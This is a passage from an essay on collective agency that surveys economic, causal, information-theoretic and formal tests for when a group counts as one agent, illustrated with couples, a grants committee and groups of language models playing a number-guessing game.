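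Browning and Chiappori tested these predictions on a series of Canadian surveys of household spending. The data were consistent with symmetry for people living alone but not for couples, and couples didn't pool their incomes either. However, none of the tests rejected the model of two people who reach efficient outcomes. *Income and Outcomes* (Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues, 1994), a companion study of childless Canadian couples, found that how much a couple spent on each partner depended on their relative incomes and ages, and on their lifetime wealth.

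These tests need prices that vary, which a single survey may not provide. Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006), in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*, explain how to test the two-person model without price variation. The test uses several factors that affect only the couple's balance of power, such as who earns more and who brought more wealth into the marriage. Because each factor affects demand only by changing that balance, the ratio of their effects must be the same for every good if the model holds.

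Couples aren't efficient everywhere. The economist Christopher Udry found that farming households in Burkina Faso worked women's plots less intensively than men's, so they could have grown more by moving some labor and manure from the men's plots to the women's.

The Canadian result shows that a couple doesn't have one fixed set of goals, but I don't think it shows that couples aren't agents. Critch's cake-dividing robot would fail the same test, since its weights change with what it observes, and a couple would pass if José made every decision. Fitting the two-person model is also weaker evidence of acting together than it may seem. Two strangers who each buy their own lunch with their own money fit it too, because neither could do better without the other doing worse.

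### Why a market need not behave like one consumer

Suppose Nora and Sam, who have £12 each, shop separately for bread and milk. Nora always buys six loaves first and spends whatever is left on milk. Sam buys six pints of milk first and spends the rest on bread. The prices change between one week and the next:

| | Nora buys | Sam buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: milk £1, bread £2 | 6 loaves | 6 pints, 3 loaves | 6 pints, 9 loaves |
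| Week 2: milk £2, bread £1 | 6 loaves, 3 pints | 6 pints | 9 pints, 6 loaves |

Each person's choices are consistent, but their combined purchases aren't. In week 1 they spend £24 between them, when week 2's combined basket would have cost £21. In week 2 they again spend £24, when week 1's combined basket would have cost £21. A single consumer who did this would have chosen each basket in the week when the other was cheaper. That violates the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which says that if you choose A when you could have had B, you don't choose B when you could have had A.

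A market's total *excess demand* is how much of each good people want beyond what they already own. If the consumers are rational, it changes without jumps as prices change, stays the same if all prices double, and always adds up to zero in value, since people pay for what they buy with what they sell. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that, leaving out prices close to zero, any pattern with these properties is the total excess demand of some set of rational consumers. So knowing that everyone in a market is rational tells us very little about how the market as a whole will respond to prices.

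In exceptional cases, a market does behave like one large consumer. Vienneau (2013) quotes the economist S. Abu Turab Rizvi on the best-known case, in which everyone has the same tastes and anyone with twice the income would buy twice as much of everything. Rizvi calls this "an extremely special situation", and milder similarities between consumers aren't enough.

The theorem is closely related to the household test. Each additional person in a household allows one more correction of the form uᵢ × vⱼ, and once there are as many people as goods, the corrections can account for any asymmetry. The theorem doesn't imply, however, that real markets behave wildly.

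### A model of the members and a model of the group

Price tests apply only to groups that buy things. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a more general test, which makes the intentional stance precise. In outline:

1. Describe the members in a *causal game*. This has variables for their decisions, for chance events and for payoffs, and it also has a variable for the rule that produces each of these. For a decision, the rule is the member's policy.
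2. Write a simpler model in which a single decision-maker replaces several members.
3. Specify how to translate outcomes from the detailed model into the simple one, and do the same for interventions, which are changes that we make to the rules from outside.
4. Check that the two models always agree. If we intervene in the detailed model and translate the outcome, we must get the same probabilities as if we had translated the intervention and made it in the simple model.
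5. Check that the decision-maker in the simple model is an agent, meaning that its policy is among the best for some goal whatever the other rules are.

If y is the intervention, τ translates outcomes and ω translates interventions, the fourth step requires that

τ(outcomes of the detailed model under y) = outcomes of the simple model under ω(y)

If this holds for every intervention that ω covers, including doing nothing, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. Interventions matter because a group can look like one agent for years while nothing around it changes.

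Their main example is an *actor-critic* system, a common design for programs that learn by trial and error. One part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring and aims only to predict accurately. The other, the actor, picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither aims at the reward itself. Suppose going left leads to room A 80% of the time and room B otherwise, while going right leads to A 30% of the time and B otherwise. The chance of a reward is 10% in A and 90% in B. The critic predicts 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 for left and 0.66 for right, so the actor goes right. If we swap the two rooms' chances of a reward, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor goes left.

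A single agent that wanted rewards would have done the same in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every change to the rewards and to where the actions lead, so the one-agent model passes the test. This explains why the system as a whole seems to have an incentive to influence which room it ends up in, even though a standard method for finding incentives in such diagrams suggests that neither part has one.

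The result depends on which interventions we allow. The simple model has no critic, so nothing in it corresponds to damaging the critic. If we made the critic predict the opposite of the truth, the system would seek out the room with fewer rewards, which an agent that wants rewards wouldn't do.

Having the same goal isn't enough to pass. Suppose Ines and Omar each choose between visiting a northern hall and a southern one. Visiting the northern hall together is worth 1 to each of them, visiting the southern hall together is worth 2, and visiting different halls is worth nothing. If each expects the other to go north, both will go north, since neither gains by changing plans alone. A single decision-maker would always send them both south. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a pair like this passes if each member instead chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. Whether two people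 form one agent can therefore depend on how they reason about each other.

They also prove a result that rules some agents out. Call an agent *non-trivial* if its policy changes in at least some circumstances. A decision-maker in the simple model can't be a non-trivial agent if:

- every intervention in the simple model corresponds to one in the detailed model;
- the translation never merges different values of the things that the decision-maker responds to;
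- each of the members that it replaces has a policy that stays the same whatever the other rules are.

The charity's five clerks have fixed policies of this kind. They approve any request that the fund can cover, and would keep doing so even if the money stopped reaching the halls. If nobody in a group ever adapts, the group doesn't adapt either. The condition about merging prevents a group from appearing to adapt when it doesn't. If the simple model grouped small and medium requests as "not large", the clerks might seem to become stricter about such requests when the only change was that more of the requests were medium-sized.

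This test is stricter than List's. A thermostat also has a fixed policy, since it would keep turning the heater on even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room.

### Five simulated countries

Jørgensen and colleagues tried a version of the test in a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen benefits from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffers from the world's total. The experimenters then make pollution less attractive to particular citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and ask how each country's pollution will change.

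In the simple model, the countries are the agents. Each has a utility function of the same form as a citizen's:

U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²

Here q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world's. The best choice for such a country is q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q, so it pollutes less when the world's total is higher. To find D/B for a country, the experimenters changed only the preferences of people in other countries and watched how it responded. They then trained a neural network to work out A/B from the changes to all the citizens' preferences. They tried three voting rules:

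- *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves*: citizens report their utilities, and the country picks the level with the highest total. Payments between citizens make honesty the best policy.
- *Median*: each citizen votes for a level, and the middle one wins.
- *Random dictator*: the country draws a citizen at random and does what that citizen wants.

They measured the average error on 500 new sets of changes, added up over the five countries, and compared it with a baseline that always predicts the pollution from before the changes:

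| Voting rule | Reduction in error | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

A sum of utility functions of this form has the same form, so under the first rule each country is exactly an agent of the assumed kind. This makes the result in the first row less surprising, and the remaining error comes from the network's estimates. The median result is more informative, because a country run by its median voter need not have a utility function of this form.

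Under the random dictator, a country has a coherent goal each time, that of whoever was drawn. But the goal changes with each draw, and the model has to predict what the country will do without knowing who was drawn. A country with one permanent dictator would presumably have done well.

Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism. They drew the citizens' preferences at random from hand-picked ranges. They assumed that the citizens settle into an equilibrium, in which no one could gain by changing only their own vote, and that the experimenters' changes affect A/B but not D/B. The second assumption is known to hold only for the first rule. The baseline is also easy to beat because it leaves out the changes. The network receives data on what happened to each of the 1,000 citizens, and a network that predicted pollution directly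 from this data, without treating anyone as an agent, might have done just as well.

### Ten guessers and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for a different sign of unity called *synergy*, which is information that the members carry only jointly. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a lamp lights if the coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't help you guess whether the lamp is lit, but if you see both, you know. If two people instead have copies of the same newspaper, their information about the weather is *redundant*, since either copy would be enough.

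Riedl tested groups of ten language models, mainly GPT-4.1, on a game that Robert Goldstone and colleagues had designed for people. Each player guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum of the guesses has to match a hidden target. The players don't know how many players there are or what the others guess. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

The game is hard for players who all think alike. Suppose the target is 127 and all ten players first guess the midpoint, 25. Their sum, 250, is too high. They all guess 12 next, and their sum, 120, is too low. If they keep halving the range together, they get stuck between 12 and 13, because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. To reach 127 with those two numbers, seven players must guess 13 and three must guess 12.

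Each of three conditions had 200 groups. In the plain condition, the models received only the rules and some advice on strategy. In the second, each model also had a persona, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. In the third, the models had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the conditions, so any difference in unity has to be found in how the groups played.

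One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group's error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses do. If V is the group's error, V′ is its error in the next round, X₁ to X₁₀ are the individual guesses, and I measures how much information one quantity gives about another, the score is

I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + … + I(X₁₀; V′)]

A positive score means that the group's error contains more information about the future than we get by adding up the information in each guess. When tested individually, about 3.5% of groups had a significantly positive score, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But when Riedl combined the results of all the groups, the evidence for synergy was strong in every condition.

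A second measure, synergy between pairs of players, gave different results in two versions of the analysis. In the main version, 37% of plain groups, 44% of groups with personas and 18% of groups told to think about the other players showed significant synergy. The stricter version sorted the guesses more finely and removed whatever simple programmed guessers would also have done. In that version, only groups told to think about the other players showed significant synergy.

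The conditions differed most clearly in a third measure, how well three players' guesses together predict the group's next error. It was close to zero in the first two conditions and well above zero in the last. Players in the last condition also took on the most distinct and stable roles, with some always guessing higher than others. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with a lot of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that a good team needs different contributions and a common direction.

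The results partly carried over to other models. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, solved the game in at most 14% of trials, while three larger models solved it in 51% to 75%. One of these, Qwen3, sometimes got stuck in an endless reasoning loop after feedback that 8 was too low and 9 too high, because its reasoning didn't account for the other players changing their guesses in between.

A system can have synergy without being an agent. The two coins and the lamp have synergy but no goal, and Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated thought from synergy. A group can also act as one without synergy. The replicated machines that hold a bank's accounts are exact copies, so all their information is redundant, and the score above would subtract the same information once for every copy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, accept that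 identical parts can't produce synergy. They add that researchers have several methods for separating synergy from redundancy, that some of the aims behind these methods conflict, and that no method is best for every purpose.

### Two players with intentions and a pair without

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit asks for a mathematical theory of agents made of agents, and a reader sketches a very small one in a reply to the post. Under this theory, we can credit someone with an intention if some beliefs and some goal would make their choice better than every alternative. The reader applies this to two people who each put down a penny. Each can choose heads, choose tails, or flip the coin.

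Suppose Alice and Bob each flip a coin instead of choosing which side to show. Alice may want the coins to match but believe that Bob will somehow show the opposite of whatever side she chooses, so she expects a 50% chance of a match if she flips and none if she chooses. Bob may want the coins to differ and believe that he can't outguess Alice. So we can credit each of them with an intention.

We can't attribute an intention to the pair in the same way, because no goal makes its choice the only best one. Each member flips a coin, so the four results (two heads, two tails, and one of each either way round) are equally likely. Whatever the pair's goal is, the value of flipping is the average value of these results, which can't be higher than the value of the best one. The pair could have guaranteed that best result by choosing the right sides instead of flipping. If both had chosen heads, the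 pair could have an intention, since two heads might be what it wants.

The model separates the two levels neatly, but two strangers who have never heard of each other and both happen to choose heads also qualify as a pair with an intention.

### Goals that fit anything

Each of these tests detects something different, and something that is hardly one agent can pass each of them:

| Test | What it detects | What else can pass |
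|---|---|---|
| Symmetric demand | One stable set of goals behind a group's purchases | A couple in which one partner decides everything |
| Causal abstraction | Responses to change that fit a single goal | Any group, if the goal treats all outcomes alike |
| Synergy | Information that members carry only jointly | Two coins and a lamp |
| Only best choice | A choice that some goal would single out | Two strangers who both choose heads |

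A goal that treats all outcomes alike is a general problem for these tests. If a group doesn't care what happens, everything it does is among the best things it could do, so any behavior can be described as pursuing that goal. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this description is never wrong because it predicts nothing. Their definition of a non-trivial agent doesn't fully exclude such a goal, since a group that changed its policy at random would still pursue it perfectly. Economists exclude it by assuming that people prefer more to less. The pennies model excludes it by requiring a single best choice, but allows another empty goal, which is to do exactly what one did.

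The best protection is to work out the goal from some of a group's behavior and use it to predict the rest. The simulation does this by testing the countries on changes the network hasn't seen. We could do something similar with the grants committee by inferring its priorities from ten years of decisions and using them to predict its decisions over the next five.

Nobody seems to have run any of these tests on the same groups with and without shared records. The simulated countries vote without any history, and the pennies model has no past. Browning and Chiappori's surveys covered what households bought, so they don't show whether couples who kept a joint account book shopped more like one person. Jørgensen and colleagues mention shared memory only as something language models might use to coordinate. Each of Riedl's players saw a record of its own past guesses and the group's results, but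 this was true in all three conditions. Riedl thinks this history helped the players settle into their roles. Removing it from half the groups would be an easy way to test this, and so would adding a log of everyone's guesses. Han varied what language models could read in a shared table, but measured whether they got the right answer, not whether they behaved as one agent.

We could also apply the causal test to a record by slipping a false note about missing accounts into the committee's archive and seeing whether the vote changes as it would for a single agent with the same goal. But the simple model could treat the archive either as part of the decision-maker, so that we have tampered with its memory, or as something outside it, so that we have given it false evidence. If both versions predict the vote equally well, we can't tell from the test which is right.

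## What a theory of composing agents would need

We would need a theory of how agents combine into larger agents to explain how the grants committee's beliefs and goals come from those of Ines, Omar and Ruth, and what would change if the committee gained a fourth member or lost its archive. A test may show that the committee behaves like one agent, but it doesn't explain either of these things.

Kulveit compares the present situation to the time before game theory. Generals, gamblers and chess players all knew a good deal about conflict, but nobody had noticed that one piece of mathematics could cover all of it. Kulveit wants something similar for agents made of agents, and sets three requirements:

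- Wholes and parts are the same type of mathematical object.
- The theory can describe real cases, such as companies, states and people with conflicting desires.
- The objects have beliefs and goals, which can differ between levels and can be about other levels. A company might want its employees to be more loyal, for example.

Kulveit hopes such a theory could eventually explain what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. For example, some people suppress a desire that gets in the way, while others look for a way to partly satisfy it. At present we can describe this difference only informally.

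### Why votes and contracts fall short

The requirement about types lets a theory's rule for combining agents also apply to the groups it forms. If people combine into a department, and the department is the same type of thing as a person, departments can combine into a company by the same rule.

Most models of voting don't allow this. Each voter has preferences and may vote strategically, but the voting rule only turns ballots into a result. It has no preferences, so it can't be a voter in a larger election. We could try treating the majority's ranking as the group's preferences, but suppose the members rank three repairs as follows:

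| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Roof | Boiler | Windows |
| Omar | Boiler | Windows | Roof |
| Ruth | Windows | Roof | Boiler |

A majority prefers the roof to the boiler, the boiler to the windows, and the windows to the roof, even though the model doesn't allow any individual voter to have circular preferences. Pettit's repaired procedures do better because they turn consistent individual judgments into consistent group judgments, but judgments are only one part of an agent.

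Some economists describe a firm as a web of contracts among owners, workers and suppliers. Contracts specify who owes what to whom, but they have no beliefs or desires. So if the workers are agents, this theory makes the firm a different type of thing from its workers.

The same gap exists in software. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) holds that software agents combine by delegating goals to each other, but leaves open what else must be passed on with a goal. The candidates include authority, budget, constraints and the power to revoke the task. If the committee lets Ruth approve small grants over the summer, and she hires a surveyor to choose among them, somebody has to decide whether her spending limit also applies to the surveyor.

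### A coalition instead of a merger

Harsanyi's weighted sum meets the requirement about types, because it combines utility maximizers into another utility maximizer. Richard Ngo, who worked with Lee on pooling, thinks merging members this way is too rigid. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible for themselves, and every extra slice is worth the same to them. A merged agent that gives them equal weight doesn't care who gets the cake. If delivering to Alice is a penny cheaper, it will send every cake to her.

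A critic replied that this is a minor problem. If each extra slice is worth less than the last, as it usually is for people, the weighted sum will tend to split the cake. And if Alice and Bob don't know in advance whose deliveries will be cheaper, both can expect to gain from the arrangement, because it gets more cake for the money. Ngo accepted these points. But a merger still relies on honest members, since Bob could get all the cake by understating the cost of his deliveries by twopence. The critic was more sympathetic to objections based on private information, and to the worry that members may categorize the world so differently that their utilities aren't about the same outcomes.

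Ngo's alternative is *coalitional agency*, in which the members stay separate and reach decisions through procedures that give them little reason to lie. Three familiar procedures could do different parts of the work:

- A *prediction market* combines beliefs. Members trade tickets that pay £1 if, say, a hall closes this year. If tickets cost 60p and Omar thinks the hall has an 80% chance of closing, he expects to profit by buying, and his purchases push the price up. The price then serves as the group's probability.
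- An *auction* decides who gets something scarce, such as a day of the surveyor's time. If the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the day is worth to them.
- A *vote* can settle what the group should aim for. It is the weakest of the three at securing honesty, because any voting rule with at least three possible results, unless it uses chance or has a dictator, sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences.

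A coalition of this kind has prices that are something like beliefs and votes that are something like goals, so it might join a larger coalition as a member. This is why Ngo prefers "coalitional" to "hierarchical". Coalitions usually divide into smaller coalitions. A theory whose three layers do different jobs is hierarchical but not *scale-free*, which would require it to describe every level in the same way.

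The proposal is still more a direction for research than a finished theory. It also depends on someone recording how much money each trader has, because traders who predict well earn money and can then move prices more. If the market lost these records, its members would no longer know whose beliefs should count most.

### Groups described by memory and mechanisms

*Design lenses for optimizing macroagents*, another proposal from 2026, does not try to make the whole the same type of thing as its parts. Its *macroagents* are processes that optimize for something and have agents among their parts. The author appears to be the alignment researcher Simon Skade, because according to the proposal, the same person wrote *What values may an AI learn?*, an essay Skade published in January 2026.

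Skade describes a macroagent by its memory, its mechanisms and its "agentic subsystems". The committee's memory would be the minute book, the archive and whatever else its members know from serving on it. Its mechanisms would include majority voting, the rule for replacing members, and the treasurer's practice of paying only what the minutes approve. The subsystems are Ines, Omar and Ruth. Skade compares memory to a database and mechanisms to code, but neither has to be written down. A builder's bad reputation, for example, can be part of a community's memory.

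The scheme also separates saved information, such as a referee's letter in the archive, from beliefs. "The money will last twelve months" is a belief that one person works out and announces, while a market price is a belief that combines what several people think. Skade points out that many macroagents have no combined beliefs.

On this view, most macroagents are not agents, though there may be no sharp boundary and an extremely coherent one might qualify. Macroagents can still contain other macroagents, as a market contains companies. A company must then be enough of an agent to be a subsystem of the market, even though it usually isn't an agent. Skade could say that "agentic" covers more than "agent", but we would need to know how much more.

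Skade is also cautious about prediction markets. Traders may profit by causing the event they bet on, and markets can mislead a group that uses them to make decisions. Suppose the committee runs a market on whether a hall will survive if it gets a grant, and cancels all bets if there is no grant. Traders know that the committee will pay only if the surveyor's report is good. A hall with a good report would probably survive anyway, so the price will be high even if the money makes no difference. The committee needs to know how much the grant would improve the hall's chances, and the price doesn't separate that from the effect of the good report.

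### Combining agents with things that are not agents

Skade's scheme at least has a place for records such as minute books, which are not agents and so are left out of a theory that only combines agents with other agents.

We could count the minute book as a very simple agent. *Notes on Compositional Agency* attributes to the biologist Michael Levin the view that there is no strict line between agents and other things. If we scored systems for agency, a system with a given score would consist of parts that score slightly less. That may be plausible for a body and its organs, but a minute book is much less of an agent than Ruth. It would also clearly fail the stricter requirement Ngo suggests, that a subagent must be aware of its situation and respond strategically to it.

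We could instead treat records as part of the environment, where members consult them as they would a newspaper, and the theory would combine only people. But the committee of year fifteen shares no members with the committee of year one, so we couldn't then explain how they are the same agent by pointing to anything they both contain.

A third approach uses a broader type. We can describe Ines as a state machine, like one of Lamport's legislators. The minute book is a state machine too, since writing in it changes its state, and its contents determine what a reader sees. If we connect state machines, we get another state machine. People, books and committees are then all the same type of object, and we can combine them freely.

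But thermostats and filing cabinets are also state machines, so the theory would need a further result on when connected machines, only some of which are agents, form a machine with beliefs and goals. This result should explain why three people with an archive might qualify while an archive without readers doesn't. None of the formal candidates below provides it.

### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start from what an agent can do and set aside what it believes or wants. A frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of:

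- a set A of acts that the agent can choose;
- a set E of states that the environment can be in;
- a function that gives a world a · e in W for each act a and state e.

Suppose the charity's bank pays a cheque only if both Ines and Omar sign it and the account has enough money. If W contains just two worlds, "paid" and "unpaid", then Ines's frame is:

| | Omar signs, enough money | Omar signs, too little | Omar refuses, enough money | Omar refuses, too little |
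|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines signs | Paid | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid |
| Ines refuses | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid |

To combine two agents into a team, Garrabrant's wider theory uses the *tensor product*. Let Ines's frame have acts A and environment E, and let Omar's have acts B and environment F. The team's acts are all pairs (a, b). Each state of the team's environment is a pair of functions, g from A to F and h from B to E, such that for every a and b

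a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a)

where ⋆ is the function in Omar's frame. Here g gives the environment that Omar faces once Ines has chosen, and h does the same for Ines. The equation requires both of them to end up in the same world.

If each world specifies both signatures and the state of the account, the team has four acts and its environment has two states, enough money or too little. Omar's signature, which was part of Ines's environment, is now part of the team's choice. If we go back to describing worlds only as "paid" or "unpaid", three of the four acts have the same results. Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical rows as one act, so the two people's signatures become a single committee decision, to pay or not to pay.

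But we can simplify Ines's own frame in the same way, by merging the last three columns of her table, which are identical. Her frame is then the same as the team's, so the simplified frames don't distinguish Ines, who needs Omar's signature, from the two of them together. The difference is that she is less likely to get the cheque paid, which frames can't represent because they contain no probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probability, and most of what is needed for utility, to future work.

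The theory is more informative about subagents, which it divides into two kinds. Ines is a *multiplicative* subagent of the team because her act and Omar's together make up the team's act. An *additive* subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options. A committee that has bound itself to give no grant above £5,000 is an additive subagent of the committee it was before. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can get from an agent to any of its subagents by removing options and then picking out a member. A log of binding resolutions fits this well because each entry removes options, but a frame does not explain why the members obey the log.

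Frames also allow a group to have options that none of its members has, whereas in most voting models the group and its members all rank the same alternatives. But the "agent" in a frame is just whatever picks the row. If we swap the rows and columns, the bank account counts as the agent, and whether it contains enough money counts as its choice. We could also give the minute book a frame, so the theory can combine people with records only because it doesn't distinguish between them.

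### Markov blankets

Kulveit is attracted to active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes perception, goals and action all in terms of beliefs. Its supporters often mark the boundary of an agent with a *Markov blanket*. If μ stands for the states inside a system and η for those outside, the states b form a blanket between them when

P(μ, η | b) = P(μ | b) × P(η | b)

Once we know the state of the blanket, knowing the inside gives us no further information about the outside, and vice versa. The blanket's sensory states carry influence inward, and its active states carry it outward. For the committee, these might be the applications it receives and the payments it makes. Blankets can nest, with cells inside organs inside a body, and the same formula applies at every level.

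Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues criticized this use of the idea in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). Markov blankets began as a statistical tool, and which states form a blanket depends on which variables we put in the model. If we learn that Omar drinks with a builder on Fridays, we have to add their conversations to the committee's blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues call blankets in this statistical sense "Pearl blankets", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and distinguish them from "Friston blankets", after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. The mathematics supports Pearl blankets, but getting from them to Friston blankets takes further philosophical assumptions.

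It seems reasonable for a defender to say that the best available model is our best guide to real boundaries, but that wouldn't make the things inside those boundaries agents. People in a supermarket affect the street mainly through its doors and telephones, so they have something close to a Markov blanket, but they have no goals as a group.

### Information carried into the future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, look for boundaries in how things change over time. They want a procedure that could find the individuals on another planet without assuming what life there looks like. Their idea is that an individual carries information from its past into its future. Let Sₙ be the state of a candidate system at step n, and Eₙ the state of its environment. The total information that both give about the system's next state is

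I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ, Eₙ) = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ) + I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

The first term on the right is the system's *autonomy*, or how well its present state predicts its future. The second is how much the environment adds to that prediction, which should be low for an individual. Both come in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals, as an ant colony contains ants.

To find the boundary, we move things from the environment into the system and see what changes. Suppose the archive shows whether a hall has accounted for an old grant, and an outsider thinks either answer is equally likely. The members don't know the answer, but they will search the archive next month and vote according to what they find. If the system includes only the members, its autonomy is 0 bits and the environment adds 1 bit. If we include the archive, autonomy rises to 1 bit and the environment adds nothing, so the archive is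 part of the individual.

After the search, the members remember the answer, so including the archive no longer improves predictions. By this measure, the archive stops being part of the committee once somebody has read it. A defender could reply that the members will always have other files left to read, so the archive as a whole keeps contributing.

The minute book raises a related problem. Suppose the members all follow the grant limit in the book and also know it by heart. We can credit either the members or the book with carrying the limit forward, and whichever we choose, the other adds nothing. Krakauer and colleagues recognize that such information can be divided in more than one way. To help decide, we could secretly alter the limit in the book and see which limit the members apply next month.

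*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) includes interventions in its definition of an individual. It studies patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple rules, and starts from the problem of exact copies. Two copies have the same content, so no measure of content can distinguish them. The charity's five clerks with their matching ledgers would pose the same problem. Individuals in this theory can also split and merge, as charities do.

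Another weakness of Krakauer and colleagues' autonomy measure is that it never falls as the system grows. If we add the village pub to the committee, autonomy goes up just because a pub that is open this month will probably be open next month. We therefore also have to check that the environment's contribution falls when we add something, and it doesn't fall when we add the pub. The results also depend on the time scale and on how we divide the world into variables, and Krakauer and colleagues have no general method for choosing either in advance. Finally, the measure ignores goals, so a filing cabinet can score very well on it, which makes it better suited to testing whether something is one thing than whether it is an agent.

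### What else the theory has to handle

Real groups replace their members. Krakauer and colleagues can allow for this because they treat an individual as a process, not a list of parts. A frame has a fixed set of acts, so a new member requires a new frame. Lee and colleagues prove that if a group can be made up of members who all gain, so can any group with nearly the same probabilities. But replacing one member of a committee of three may change the probabilities too much for this result to apply.

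The theory should also describe conflict between a whole and its parts. Skade notes that companies often pursue profit with fewer scruples than most of their employees have, so a company's goals can't simply be a weighted sum of theirs. Trying to fix such a conflict can have side effects. In Lee and colleagues' model, if a company gives its ethics officer more weight but keeps its overall behavior nearly the same, either people who lean the same way as the officer must lose weight or people who lean the opposite way must gain it.

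Agency probably comes in degrees, but a larger system doesn't necessarily have more of it. Three people who meet once a month to discuss village halls seem to form much less of an agent than any one of them. A theory in which combining agents always produces a slightly better agent would get this case wrong.

Members also can't tell each other everything. *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that groups of more than about a thousand people communicate too little to share complex values, so they fall back on the one goal that everyone can expect everyone else to accept, which is to keep the group going. The evidence is a handful of examples, such as communist states that turned to nationalism. There is also a selection effect, because groups that didn't try to survive are less likely to still exist. And writing a goal down makes it easier to share. A charity with five thousand volunteers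 can send them all the goal on page one of the minute book, though it can't be sure that they will read it or interpret it alike.

### Whether the theory has to be uniform

Skade doubts that a scale-free theory of agency is a promising goal and prefers to keep separate concepts for agents such as humans and for the groups they form. Another critic thinks a naive version of such a theory would fail to predict some things we care about. We might learn from it that companies plan about as far ahead as they can expect to survive, and that ants in a colony cooperate because they live or die together, but it wouldn't explain how millions of strangers came to build a country with a space program. We would also need to know how intelligent creatures extend their values beyond the groups they evolved in to explain that.

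This is a good reason not to expect too much of a theory of composition, but such a theory could still be useful. Game theory has the same limitation and is useful because it treats a person, a firm and a state alike as players, even though it can't predict what a particular firm will want or explain how the firm became a player.

A reader of Kulveit's proposal agrees that we should find out when a system of agents counts as one agent, but thinks we first need a better theory of single agents. If we can't yet say exactly what gives one person beliefs and goals, it will be hard to prove that three people and an archive have them. But groups are in one way easier to study than brains, because we can read their minutes and ask their members what they were thinking.

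| Requirement | Coalitional agency | Macroagents | Cartesian frames | Markov blankets | Krakauer and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of object at every level | Yes, as an aim | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Describes real cases | Informally | Informally | Simple choices only | Disputed | Yes, given good measurements |
| Beliefs and goals | Yes, from markets and votes | In some groups | No | Only with active inference added | No |
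| Goals about other levels | Not worked out | Informally | No | Not by themselves | No |
| Place for records | Ledgers of who owns what | Memory | Same as anything else | Depends on the model | Inside if they improve prediction |
| Changing membership | Not worked out | Rules for replacing members | No | Not settled | Yes, if information carries over |
| Conflict between levels | Procedures that reward honesty | Study of incentives | No | No | No |
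| Degrees of agency | Not worked out | Informally | No | No | Degrees of individuality only |
| Limited communication | Prices summarize what traders know | Study of how information travels | No | Limits what crosses the boundary | No |
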